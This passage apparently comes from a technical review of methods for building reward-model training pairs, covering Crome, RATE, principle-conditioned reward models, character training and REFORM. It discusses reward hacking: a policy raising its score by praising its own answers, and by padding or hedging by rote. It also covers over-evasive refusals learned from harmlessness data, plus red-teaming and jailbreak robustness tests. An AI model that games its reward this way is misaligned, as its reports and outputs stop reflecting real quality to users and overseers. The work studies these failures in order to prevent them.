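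A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the RewardBench examples in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding stray punctuation. The pairwise version of Crome averaged about 73%, compared with 64% to 65% for RRM and 60% for the plain model. It beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, by 9.1 points on average. The median gain was 5.6 points; the average was higher because three jailbreak prompts (text designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training) produced gains of 28 to 51 points. Crome did 31 points worse than RRM when the winning and losing pieces of code each had the other pasted after them.

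The experiments with different tie pairs show what each part of Crome does. Besides making ties with an irrelevant question, Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrasing an answer, and rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. The figures are the pairwise model's gains over RRM, in points.

| Tie pairs added to the edited pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | reWordBench average |
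| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Matched content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Irrelevant question and matched content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

Irrelevant-question ties help on RewardBench but slightly hurt on reWordBench, so these figures don't support the paper's claim that every kind of tie pair beats having none. The drop on reWordBench is odd for a technique intended to make the model ignore superficial changes. Nearly all of the benefit of these ties is on Chat-Hard. The gains on safety (13.5 points) and reasoning (7.0 points) appear without any tie pairs, so they must come from the edited answers.

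Crome also improved policies. When Gemma-2-9B was trained with DPO on pairs labelled by each reward model, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 59.9% with Crome, 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the plain model. In a safety test where the reward model chose the best of 32 responses to each harmful prompt, 39.4% of attacks succeeded with Crome and 42.1% with the plain model. However, the responses Crome chose were less safe when it had more to choose from, as only 32.2% of attacks succeeded when it chose between two.

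### A theorem that assumes perfect edits

An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), includes a theorem about why edited pairs should work. It makes five assumptions:

- Every attribute is either present or absent.
- The true reward depends only on the attributes that matter, through a formula with few terms that involve at most two attributes each.
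- The learned reward may use spurious attributes too, alone or in combination with the others.
- Changing an attribute that matters never changes a spurious one.
- Each edit flips exactly one attribute that matters and leaves the others as they were.

Let k be the number of attributes that matter, ℓ the number of spurious ones and m the number of edited pairs. For a form of regression that limits the total size of the weights, the error in the learned weights is then roughly proportional to

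S × (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where S is the total size of the true weights outside the largest few. The attraction is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With k = 5, going from 10 spurious attributes to 100,000 only about doubles the square-root term. If the true reward depends on few enough terms, S is zero and so is the bound.

The fourth assumption assumes away the main practical difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues say that some spurious attributes get "dragged along" when an edit changes something that matters, and give this as a reason for adding tie pairs. The result is therefore best read as describing what perfect edits would achieve. The ICLR version no longer presents the theorem but keeps a remark about its error bound.

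### When the edit changes something else too

Caveats add length, so suppose a designer makes 1,000 candour pairs in which the candid version is 40 words longer on average. For now, to keep the arithmetic simple, let the difference be exactly 40 words in every pair, and measure length in units of 40 words. Then Δ is 1 for both candour and length, so their weights rise equally from zero, as the weights did when accuracy and candour always varied together. If training stops when the weights add up to 2, each is 1, and the model ranks the training pairs correctly with probability 0.88. The training loss doesn't reveal that the model has also learned to reward length.

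Now suppose the model scores a candid answer and an overconfident one that is 80 words longer. The gap in scores is 1 − 2 = −1, so the model assigns a probability of only 0.27 to the candid answer being preferred. A policy trained with this model could raise its reward by padding its answers instead of expressing uncertainty.

The designer can detect the problem before training by measuring other attributes in both responses of every pair and comparing the differences across the whole set. In real data, the extra length would vary. If it averaged 40 words, with a standard deviation of 45 and a roughly normal distribution, the candid response would be longer in 81% of pairs, and a rule that always picks the longer response would match the label equally often. If length were unrelated to the label, the rule would match it 50% of the time, give or take about three points for 1,000 pairs.

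The same comparison works for anything a program can detect, such as bullet points, digits or the first word of the response. Attributes like politeness need a judge model. The designer can also train a small classifier to tell rewrites from originals, to look for traces that nobody has listed. If the classifier succeeds, the next step is to check whether rewrites are "chosen" as often as "rejected".

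There are three main remedies, which fix different problems.

**Matching length.** The designer can set a word limit in the instruction and discard pairs whose lengths differ too much. But if the model fits a caveat in by cutting details about the trials, the candid responses will also be less detailed. It is safer to trim the candid response in half of the pairs and pad the overconfident one with neutral detail in the other half.

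**Editing in both directions.** If every rewrite makes an answer more candid, then every chosen response is a rewrite, and the reward model can learn to favour the rewriter's style. Crome avoids this by making both upgrades and degradations, so the rewrite is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. When the two kinds are equally common, the traces of rewriting cancel on average, but differences in length do not. If adding caveats makes one answer 40 words longer and removing them makes another 40 words shorter, the chosen response is 40 words longer in both pairs.

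**Adding tie pairs.** In the example, both weights have reached 1. Adding a tie pair, whose answers are equally candid but differ in length by 40 words, lowers the length weight by 0.23η, because the model gives the longer answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred. Another candour pair raises both weights by 0.12η. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the length weight falls while the candour weight keeps rising.

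### Rewriting the rewrite

Unintended changes made during rewriting also distort measurements of what a reward model has learned. Srivastava and colleagues cite RATE, a method published by Reber, Richardson and colleagues in 2024, and mention edits that made a text more formal or removed its HTML tags when the instruction was to change a different attribute. RATE corrects for this by rewriting the text twice and comparing the two rewrites, without using the original in the comparison.

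Suppose a reward model gives one point for candour and 0.6 points for the polish that a rewriter adds to any text. A candid original scores 3.0. Its overconfident rewrite loses a point for candour and gains 0.6 for polish, so it scores 2.6. Comparing the two would suggest that candour is worth only 0.4 points. If the rewriter then makes the overconfident version candid again, the result scores 3.6. Both rewrites have the added polish, so the difference between their scores is the correct value of candour, 1.0. If the original had been overconfident, comparing it with a single candid rewrite would have overestimated the value of candour at 1.6.

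The correction assumes that a response rewritten twice has about the same traces of rewriting as a response rewritten once. If the second rewrite added another 0.3 points of polish, the estimate would be 1.3. The correction also can't remove differences that come with the attribute itself. For example, the candid version will still be longer than the overconfident one.

RATE was designed for evaluation, but the same idea can also produce training data. The two rewritten versions make a contrastive pair in which both texts have been through the rewriter. The original and its restored version make a tie pair, because they are equally candid and differ mainly in traces of rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues describe such ties as a way to cancel biases that editing introduces.

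### Separating length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and asked GPT-4o-mini for two kinds of rewrite. One changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding filler or cutting repetition. The other changes the content but keeps the length, for example by removing a detail or substituting different information. They sorted responses into five length bands and treated two responses in the same band as equally long. They used a small classifier to check whether the meaning was preserved.

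These checks removed well under 1% of the length edits and about 1% of the content edits, out of roughly 945,000 edits. Either GPT-4o-mini followed the instructions almost perfectly or the checks were lenient, and we can't tell which from the counts.

Next they used the length edits to find pairs where a reference reward model relied on length. If the model ranked A above B, they replaced A with a version that had the same meaning but was about as long as B. If the model then ranked B higher, length had probably caused the original ranking. Of 49,861 pairs, 47% had their ranking reversed in more than half of these tests.

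Kim and colleagues then trained reward models on about 412,000 pairs of two kinds. The first kind is reversed pairs like the one above, where the shortened A is rejected and B is chosen. These pairs correct the bias only if the reward model's ranking at equal length is sound, because that ranking supplies the new label. The second kind pairs an original response with a rewrite of the same length and worse content. The rewrite is always rejected, so traces of GPT-4o-mini's style correlate with the label. Editing in both directions would avoid this problem.

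The training removed most of the reward model's preference for length. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the original model scored that response higher 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one did so 49.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The retrained model had stopped choosing the longer response by default, but it had not learned to recognize why the shorter one was better. Its RewardBench accuracy moved from 48.6% to 50.6%, also about chance.

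Even so, the policy's length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained with the original reward model, and its responses were 45% shorter on average. As with RLCD, the reward model's benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to how useful it would be in training.

Crome did better at recognizing good short answers. On 761 RewardBench pairs where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter, its pairwise model scored 83.2%, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the plain model. The two studies used different tests and models, and Kim and colleagues started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a much weaker model, so the training pairs may explain little of the gap between the studies.

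### Auditing the edit

When an edit should change only length, it is useful to check whether the meaning survived. For most target attributes, the designer also needs to check whether the edit changed the attribute as intended. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) use a separate model for this second check in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. They were training small judges that decide whether a single response meets a criterion, rather than reward models, but the pairs have the same structure.

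For each labelled response, DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another response to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two, once in each order, and the pair passes only if both verdicts match the intended labels. If the pair fails, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times, before abandoning the item. Comparing in both orders guards against position bias, because if DeepSeek-R1 favoured whichever response came first, its two verdicts would contradict each other.

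Judging by the sizes of the training sets, about 91% of items ended up with an accepted pair. The rate was 99% for whether a text reads as AI-generated and 85% for factual correctness. Retries help reach these rates, but they also give bad edits more chances to pass. An auditor guessing at random would accept 25% of pairs on the first attempt and 58% within three attempts.

Adding the accepted pairs to the ordinary labelled responses raised the average F1 score (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) from 87.9 to 90.4 across six criteria. The largest gain was on hallucination, from 94.9 to 99.6, and the gain on unsafe content was within the variation between runs. These comparisons support using the pairs, but none of them isolates the audit's contribution.

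The audit also doesn't check whether the rewrite changed anything besides the label. Zangooei and colleagues say that the two responses differ only in whether they meet the criterion, with style, length and topic held fixed. In their example, a user asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer explains in 33 words how close to stand and when to act. The replacement is a 48-word refusal that starts with "I cannot and will not" and offers advice on protecting belongings. The pair passes because the label flipped, but the tone, length and most of the content changed too. A judge trained on such pairs could learn to rely largely on the opening words of a refusal.

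For the candour pairs, the auditor should therefore judge both which response claims more than the trials support and whether the two responses report the trials in the same way. If they report the trials differently, the auditor should reject the pair. Comparing lengths and other countable attributes across the set is still necessary, because a difference of a few words can look harmless in each pair but predict the label.

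### Rewrites at several levels

Most of these methods produce two versions of a response, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Zangooei and colleagues suggest extending their method to a rating scale, with each edit moving a response by one level. A designer could then compare responses at neighbouring levels instead of only those at the extremes.

Suppose a model writes the migraine answer at five levels of candour, from "this is proven to work" at level 1 to a precise account of how little the trials show at level 5. If training uses only levels 1 and 5, a reward model that scores the five versions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 has the same loss as one that scores them 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4, because both give level 5 a 0.98 probability of being preferred. But the second model gives a policy no added reward for moving from level 1 to level 4. Pairs of neighbouring levels distinguish the two models,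 because the first gives the more candid version a probability of 0.73 in every pair, while the second gives it 0.5 in three of the four.

Graded rewrites can also show where more of an attribute stops being better. The designer could add a sixth version that claims we can learn nothing from the trials, and label level 5 as the better response. Like the "understates" prompt, this teaches the model to penalize needless doubt.

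However, judges make more mistakes on nearly equal responses, so the pairs that would add the most detail are also the most likely to have wrong labels. Unintended differences also matter more in these pairs. If moving up one level changes the strength of a claim only slightly but still adds a 15-word sentence, length may be the easier difference for the reward model to learn.

### Attributes that cannot change alone

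Some attributes can't be changed alone, even by a perfect rewriter. Making an answer more accurate, for instance, changes what it says. In one of Crome's examples, the original answer is about two causes of global warming. The version rewritten for accuracy also explains how greenhouse gases trap heat, so it is more detailed. The version rewritten for conciseness is necessarily shorter. Conciseness counts as an attribute that matters in this example, but length is one of the paper's standard examples of a spurious attribute.

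Kim and colleagues treat each possible response as a point with a content coordinate and a length coordinate. Natural responses occupy only part of this space because people who say more usually write more, so changing one coordinate tends to change the other. They compare this to editing a photograph, where changing a person's hairstyle can also change their apparent gender. Their method assumes that a rewrite can leave the natural region and change one coordinate at a time. This is plausible when a response contains filler, but less so when a dense 50-word answer has to be cut to 20 words without losing content.

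For attributes like these, the designer has to decide which changes are part of the attribute and which are side effects. An accuracy edit has to change the content, but not the amount of detail. Replacing "two trials" with "twelve trials" makes the answer false while keeping its length and tone. Any single edit of this kind also teaches the reward model something irrelevant, such as a preference for the word "two". Across thousands of edits, the designer can vary the subject, the kind of error and the direction of the change, exaggerating some numbers and understating others, so that no particular wording is consistently preferred, even though every pair differs in more than accuracy.

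## Conditioning pairs on a written principle

Designers use written principles, such as "The response should state how much the evidence settles", to label existing responses, generate the better response in a pair, or give the reward model an extra input. Unlike labelling, generation makes the two responses differ more in the target attribute. Giving the principle to the reward model lets a designer change the target attribute after training.

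### Labelling existing responses

Constitutional AI, introduced by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, established the labelling step, and *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) follows the same procedure. It is RLAIF with a stated criterion. The judge, here the policy itself, receives a principle along with the prompt and two responses marked (A) and (B). The response whose letter has the higher next-token probability becomes the chosen one. Sun and colleagues average the results over both orders to cancel position bias. A well-written principle may stop the judge from rewarding confident text by default, but it can't make the two responses differ more than they already do.

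In Constitutional AI, the reward model trains on the labels but not on the principles used to produce them. If half the labels come from a principle about candour and half from one about brevity, the reward model learns a blend of the two. A designer who later wants only candour has to relabel the data and train again.

### Generating the chosen response

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) uses principles to give a chatbot a persona. Each persona has a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter." One of the 11 constitutions, "flourishing", describes an assistant that tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, and another describes a saboteur.

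The pairs come from two models, a teacher (GLM 4.5 Air) and a smaller student, which is the policy in training:

1. Collect prompts from a public dataset, and add prompts that bear on each statement in the constitution.
2. Put the constitution in the teacher's system prompt, with an instruction to embody it, and have the teacher answer. This is the chosen response.
3. Have the student answer the same prompt without the constitution. This is the rejected response.
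4. Remove the system prompt, leaving the user's prompt and the two responses.
5. Train the student on the pairs with DPO.

Here the rejected response is the student's ordinary answer, so training directly targets the behavior the designer wants to change. RLCD's negative prompts, by contrast, could produce exaggerated responses that a policy would rarely write.

Maiya and colleagues then add a stage called introspection, which uses no preference pairs. The student writes 10,000 descriptions of its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these texts. They apply the whole procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

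One test measures whether the trained model shows its persona in a conversation that began without it. The original model answers a question, the user asks for more, and the trained model continues. A classifier predicts which of the 11 personas the continuation belongs to. In another test, a judge model picks the more coherent of two responses. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, then the share of coherence comparisons that the full method won. Activation steering adds a direction to the model's internal representations, as *Icon²* does.

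| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona recognized, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognized, DPO and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The pairs alone teach a recognizable persona, but introspection accounts for much of the final result.

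Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits each model tends to express. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without naming it, and had a judge identify the choice from the model's answer to a user's question. They used 25,000 such answers to give each trait an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. Traits opposed to the constitutions also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions describe only desired behavior.

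The paper's results show large changes in general abilities outside the saboteur persona, although the paper says that only this persona changed them notably. With the "flourishing" constitution, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%. The standard errors are below 1.5 points. The fall on TruthfulQA is unexpected for a persona defined by telling hard truths, though Gemma's score hardly changed.

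### Separating the trait from the teacher

The chosen and rejected responses differ in more than the constitution, because different models wrote them. GLM 4.5 Air is much larger than the students and has its own vocabulary, formatting and knowledge. In the linear example, suppose the teacher's answer exceeds the student's by 1 in candour and by 2 in general polish. Once training has moved the two scores two points apart, the weight is 0.4 on candour and 0.8 on polish.

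The rise in correlation from 0.44 to 0.87 is hard to interpret because all three students learned from one teacher, which also served as the judge. They could have become more alike even if the constitution had no effect. Comparisons between personas are more informative because all 11 personas shared the same teacher, so the differences the classifier detects must come largely from the constitutions and the prompts written for them.

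To measure the teacher's contribution, a control run could use chosen responses that GLM wrote to the same prompts without a constitution. Any change in that run would come from the teacher, and the additional change in the main run would come from the constitution. A designer could also remove the teacher's effect by having one model write both responses, one with the constitution and one without. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a similar control in a method without pairs. Its teacher has the student's original weights, and only the constitution changes between runs.

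A constitution can change more than the intended trait. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) attributes a collapse in its student models' training mainly to the constitution narrowing the teacher's range of outputs.

### Giving the principle to the reward model

An ordinary reward model computes r(prompt, response). A principle-conditioned reward model computes r(prompt, response, principle), usually by including the principle in its input text. The same response can then get different scores under different principles.

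Reversed-label pairs force the model to use this extra input. Take two accurate answers about the migraine supplement. Answer A is candid, and answer B is confident. The designer puts the pair in the training data twice:

- Under the principle "Prefer the answer that states how much the evidence settles", A is chosen.
- Under the principle "Prefer the answer that gives a clear verdict", B is chosen.

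A reward model that doesn't receive the principle has the same score gap, d = r(A) − r(B), in both examples. Its average loss over the two equals Crome's loss for a tie pair, which has its minimum, 0.693, at d = 0. The reversed labels therefore teach this model to score the two answers equally.

Let s be +1 under the candour principle and −1 under the verdict principle, and add a term v × s × candour to the score. The correct answer then leads by v under both principles. The loss on each example is 0.127 at v = 2 and 0.018 at v = 4. Both examples increase v, each by 0.05 in the first step with η = 0.1. Their effects on the ordinary candour weight, which ignores the principle, cancel if that weight starts at zero. If it starts at −1 because of an inherited bias, the combined update moves it towards zero.

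The same cancellation applies to unintended differences, even ones nobody has noticed. If A is 40 words longer than B, the longer answer is chosen once and rejected once, which doesn't teach the model to favour length in general. However, the model can still learn to favour length whenever it receives the candour principle, because the longer answer is always chosen under that principle. Reversing the label doesn't fix this, so the designer still has to vary which answer is longer.

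### Testing with reversed labels

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of this kind, built with GPT-4 Turbo. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, the other covers economics, and each is better under a different criterion. A second version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and the model has to infer what matters. People agreed with at least 95% of the labels in small samples of each version.

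Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter Mistral-based reward model on about 34,000 examples from these datasets and UltraFeedback. They also tested it on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from other researchers, in which the system prompt determines which response is better. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Criterion hidden | Criterion given | Scenario given | Multifaceted Bench, system prompt given |
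| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral reward model, before | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Mistral reward model, after | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

With the criterion hidden, every model scores close to chance, as the calculation predicts. The 86.7% in the first row shows that an ordinary reward model can use much of a written criterion without special training. The improvement on Multifaceted Bench is the best evidence here that the learning carries over to other data, because none of the fine-tuning examples came from it. The test prompts in the main dataset were also new. Most of the criteria probably were too, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote them to fit particular prompts, but the paper does not claim that the training and test criteria were separate.

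The fine-tuned model still didn't always follow its instructions. Pitis and colleagues gave it a criterion stating that the user wanted bad examples, so worse responses should get higher ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, the model normally agreed with people 77.2% of the time. Fully reversing its preferences would have reduced agreement to about 23%, but the criterion reduced it only to 51.8%. GPT-4 Turbo came closer to a full reversal, at 39.3%.

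### Principles absent from training

Sun and colleagues trained their reward model, SALMON, on principles sampled from a fixed list, and sometimes replaced a principle with its negative version. Each pair's label comes from the sampled principle that separates the two responses most clearly. The negative versions aren't always opposites of the positive ones. The positive version of "Concise" is about conveying information succinctly, but its negative version is about avoiding the question, so a reward model trained on these two could confuse brevity with directness.

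During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to raise its score by praising its own answers. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle against this and gave it to the same reward model. They tested the change on human-labelled pairs to which they added a sentence of self-praise. With general principles about helpfulness, the reward model usually preferred the self-praising answer, and its accuracy was 17.3%, far below chance. With the new principle, its accuracy was 89.8%.

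That is a large effect for one sentence, but the test is easy because the praise evidently marked the worse response. A model could get most pairs right just by penalizing the praise. On the same kind of pairs without the praise, accuracy with the new principle was 69.8%. An ordinary reward model from the same project scored 56.3% on the pairs with praise, so conditioning on general principles seems to have made this flaw much worse before the new principle corrected it.

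The effects on policies were smaller. Training with principles about honesty raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy on honesty questions from 77% to 80%, and principles about harmlessness raised its accuracy on harmlessness questions from 91% to 93%. Each category has only about 60 questions, so the gains are one or two questions each. They don't justify the paper's claim of "full control" over the reward model's preferences.

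Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained on 150 of them and tested on the other 50. Their reward model is a version of Qwen3-8B that writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks a list of responses. They trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreeing with a consensus of four language models. The same four models produced the test labels, but two people checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only the rankings that both accepted.

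| Model | Accuracy on the 50 held-out principles |
| --- | --- |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The gain of 10.6 points over the original Qwen3-8B is evidence that a reward model can get better at applying principles it hasn't trained on. The model trained by imitation did worse than the original, so adding principles to the data isn't enough on its own. GPT-4.1's score is probably inflated, since it was one of the four models that set the labels.

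A model without any principles still scored 67.4%, compared with about 50% on the reversed-label pairs. Many of the test principles must therefore favour responses that a model would prefer on general quality alone. The held-out principles come from the same writers and the same five categories as the training ones, so the result gives little evidence about a completely new kind of attribute.

Yu and colleagues also trained a policy with a single new principle and 2,000 prompts. The principle was to refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones, and gently offer alternatives when refusing. The resulting policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original Qwen3-8B and gave more constructive refusals to unsafe ones. This principle was longer and more complex than the 200 others, although safety and tone were familiar subjects.

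SALMON and RewardAnything rely heavily on language models for their labels. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, a smaller benchmark with human labels. In each of its 487 pairs, one response satisfies a principle and the other doesn't, and all three annotators had to agree on each judgment. The principles cover faults such as repetition, missing information and awkward phrasing.

The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes example preferences instead of a written principle. When the examples reversed the usual preferences, it followed them with up to 89% accuracy, even when they favoured harmful or dishonest responses. This could help with attributes that are easier to demonstrate than to describe, but the reward model will learn mistakes in the examples just as readily. *AdaPRA* (2026) uses written criteria to judge the actions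 of AI agents over long tasks, and its reward model can revise the criteria it receives.

### Writing and interpreting the principle

With a principle-conditioned reward model, a designer who notices that the policy overstates medical evidence can write a one-sentence principle against it instead of building thousands of candour pairs. The reward model needs no retraining, but the policy does, unless the designer only uses the scores to choose among its responses. Somebody still has to notice the problem and describe it. Sun and colleagues wrote their principles against self-praise, vague advice and unnecessary teaching after inspecting the policy's outputs.

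The wording of the principle affects the result. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), principles that language models generated themselves barely improved their accuracy at judging responses. Filtered principles helped more, raising accuracy on a set of difficult chat pairs from 75.9% to 77.8% for one model and from 64.0% to 68.0% for another. The filter kept principles that led to scores matching the correct labels, so the improvement shows that good principles can raise accuracy, but not how to find them when the labels are unknown.

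*C2* (2026) addresses bad criteria by training reward models with both helpful and misleading ones. This should make the model depend less on whoever writes the criterion. It could also make the model disregard an unusual principle that the designer intends, such as one that asks for a worse answer as a teaching example.

Adding more statements can make the relevant ones harder to apply. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models a user profile and two responses, and asked which response the user would prefer. Each profile had about 200 statements about values and four about aspects of style, such as confidence. Accuracy exceeded 99% when the models saw only the relevant statements, but no model reached 75% with the whole profile. The 99% is partly due to selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept only items that GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly from the relevant statements.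 Still, the drop suggests that a designer should give the reward model a few principles that apply to the prompt rather than a complete constitution.

A reward model may also apply a principle too literally. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this with written criteria for medical answers, where an answer could earn a substantial reward for naming a relevant item without analysing it. Under a candour principle, a policy could similarly learn to end every answer with "the evidence is limited", even when that is false.

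## Building pairs from cases the reward model gets wrong

Sun and colleagues read their policy's outputs and found that it praised its own answers. Designers can also search for such failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. People or models look for prompts and responses on which the target attribute fails. Someone then writes or selects a better response, and the two responses form a preference pair for training.

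### From a failure to a pair

A search for failures can target the policy or the reward model. The policy fails if it answers the migraine question with "this is proven to work", and the reward model fails if it scores that answer above a candid one. Policy failures do not always make informative pairs, because the reward model may already score the candid answer much higher, in which case training on the pair barely changes the reward model's weights.

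Editing ordinary responses produces many pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly, which is why Crome discarded most of its edits. Searching for the model's mistakes instead can also show the designer where the attribute matters. For instance, the designer might find that overconfident answers get the higher score mostly on questions about supplements. But a search only yields failures that the searcher can reach and recognize, and someone who believes in a supplement won't notice that an answer overstates the evidence for it.

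Searching for pairs the reward model gets wrong also affects the unintended differences between the answers. Suppose the model has a weight of −1 on candour and 1 on length, measured in units of 40 words. A search for candid answers that it underrates will tend to find short ones. If the candid answer is 40 words shorter than the overconfident one, it scores two points lower and P is 0.12. With η = 0.1, training on this pair raises the candour weight by 0.088 and lowers the length weight by the same amount. Lowering the length weight is useful if length is spurious. But if the search found a badly written candid answer, the same update would lower the weight on clear writing.

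### Human red-teaming for harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic built an early large collection of such pairs for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They asked crowdworkers to talk to a language model and try to provoke harmful replies. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected response in the pair. The conversation continued from that response. The first round produced 42,000 of these comparisons, plus 44,000 from separate conversations in which workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response.

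Bai and colleagues warn that focusing too much on avoiding harm can lead to "safe" responses that don't address what the user needs. The way they collected the pairs helps explain this. Once a worker has steered a conversation towards something harmful, an evasive reply is usually the less harmful of the two, so the pairs favor evasion as well as harmlessness. Preference models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both datasets helped, but how to weight them is a separate problem.

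Continuing from the worse response let workers explore bad behavior thoroughly, but it also made conversations steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend continuing from the better response. To look for failures of candour, a worker could press the chatbot for a firm verdict and then continue from whichever answer stayed closer to the evidence.

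In all three test comparisons that the same project's preference model got confidently wrong, it favoured a fluent answer with subtle errors over an honest admission of ignorance. In one of them, a user asks how US presidential elections work. People wrote both responses in that example, but the preference model had trained only on text from language models, so unfamiliar text may be part of the cause. The example would also need a new chosen response before it could be used as a training pair, because "I don't know" isn't a good answer to a question about such a well-documented subject.

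### Steering the search with the reward model's own scores

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, automate the search with a method called REFORM. It looks for good responses that the reward model underrates and bad responses that it overrates:

1. Train one policy on the preference data, and a second on the same data with the labels reversed.
2. Have the first policy write a response one token at a time. At each step, take its five most likely next tokens and choose the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest reward, with an adjustment that favours likely tokens so that the text stays readable.
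3. Do the same with the second policy, but choose tokens that give the highest reward.
4. Keep a good response only if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad one only if it scores above the original chosen response.
5. Pair each good response with the original rejected one, and each bad response with the original chosen one.
6. Train a new reward model from scratch on the original and new pairs together.

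(The printed formula for the second step has the wrong sign on the adjustment, and would favour unlikely tokens.)

As in RLCD, the label depends on how the response was produced. If steering makes the first policy write something bad, the reward model will correctly give it a low score, and the filter will keep the pair with the wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate whether samples of the responses stayed good or bad as intended, but they trained on the search results directly. The original labels also only rank one response above the other. In one of their examples, both original responses help with a serious crime, so a variant of the "chosen" one isn't clearly good.

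REFORM creates variants for only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggests that such pairs influence training most. Each selected pair gets two variants, so this adds 10% to the dataset, not the 5% that the paper mentions. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, or about two new pairs for each one selected, so either nearly every variant passed the filter or these totals count the variants before filtering.

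The experiments used Anthropic's red-teaming data and BeaverTails, another safety dataset, mostly with reward models built on Mistral 7B. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang padded the preferred responses in the test pairs, or capitalized, repeated or misspelled harmful words in them. On average, accuracy fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or with RRM, which used eight times the original amount of data, though REFORM did slightly worse on capitalization. REFORM's search did not target any of these four changes, so the result suggests that the corrections carry over to some other changes in surface form.

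Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Anthropic's data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs each, those drops are about three pairs and nine pairs, so they could be noise. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone reduced accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%, close to chance. Every new pair contradicts the model's current ranking, and without ordinary pairs nothing preserves the preferences that were correct. Policies trained with the REFORM reward model were slightly less harmful than those trained with the original and about as readable.

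REFORM doesn't need a named attribute, but its first policy must have the attribute the designer cares about. A policy trained on data in which candour never varies won't reliably write candid answers. The designer could replace the two policies with one model given RLCD's opposite prompts, then steer it towards candid answers that the reward model underrates.

### Searching along a list of attributes

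Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with a method for explaining reward models from Jiang, Bewley and colleagues' *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024). The method starts with two responses and a list of 15 attributes, including correctness, assertiveness and harmlessness. For each attribute, GPT-4o identifies the relevant words in a response, then rewrites it around those words. It worsens the response that the reward model preferred and improves the other. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute probably mattered to the original ranking.

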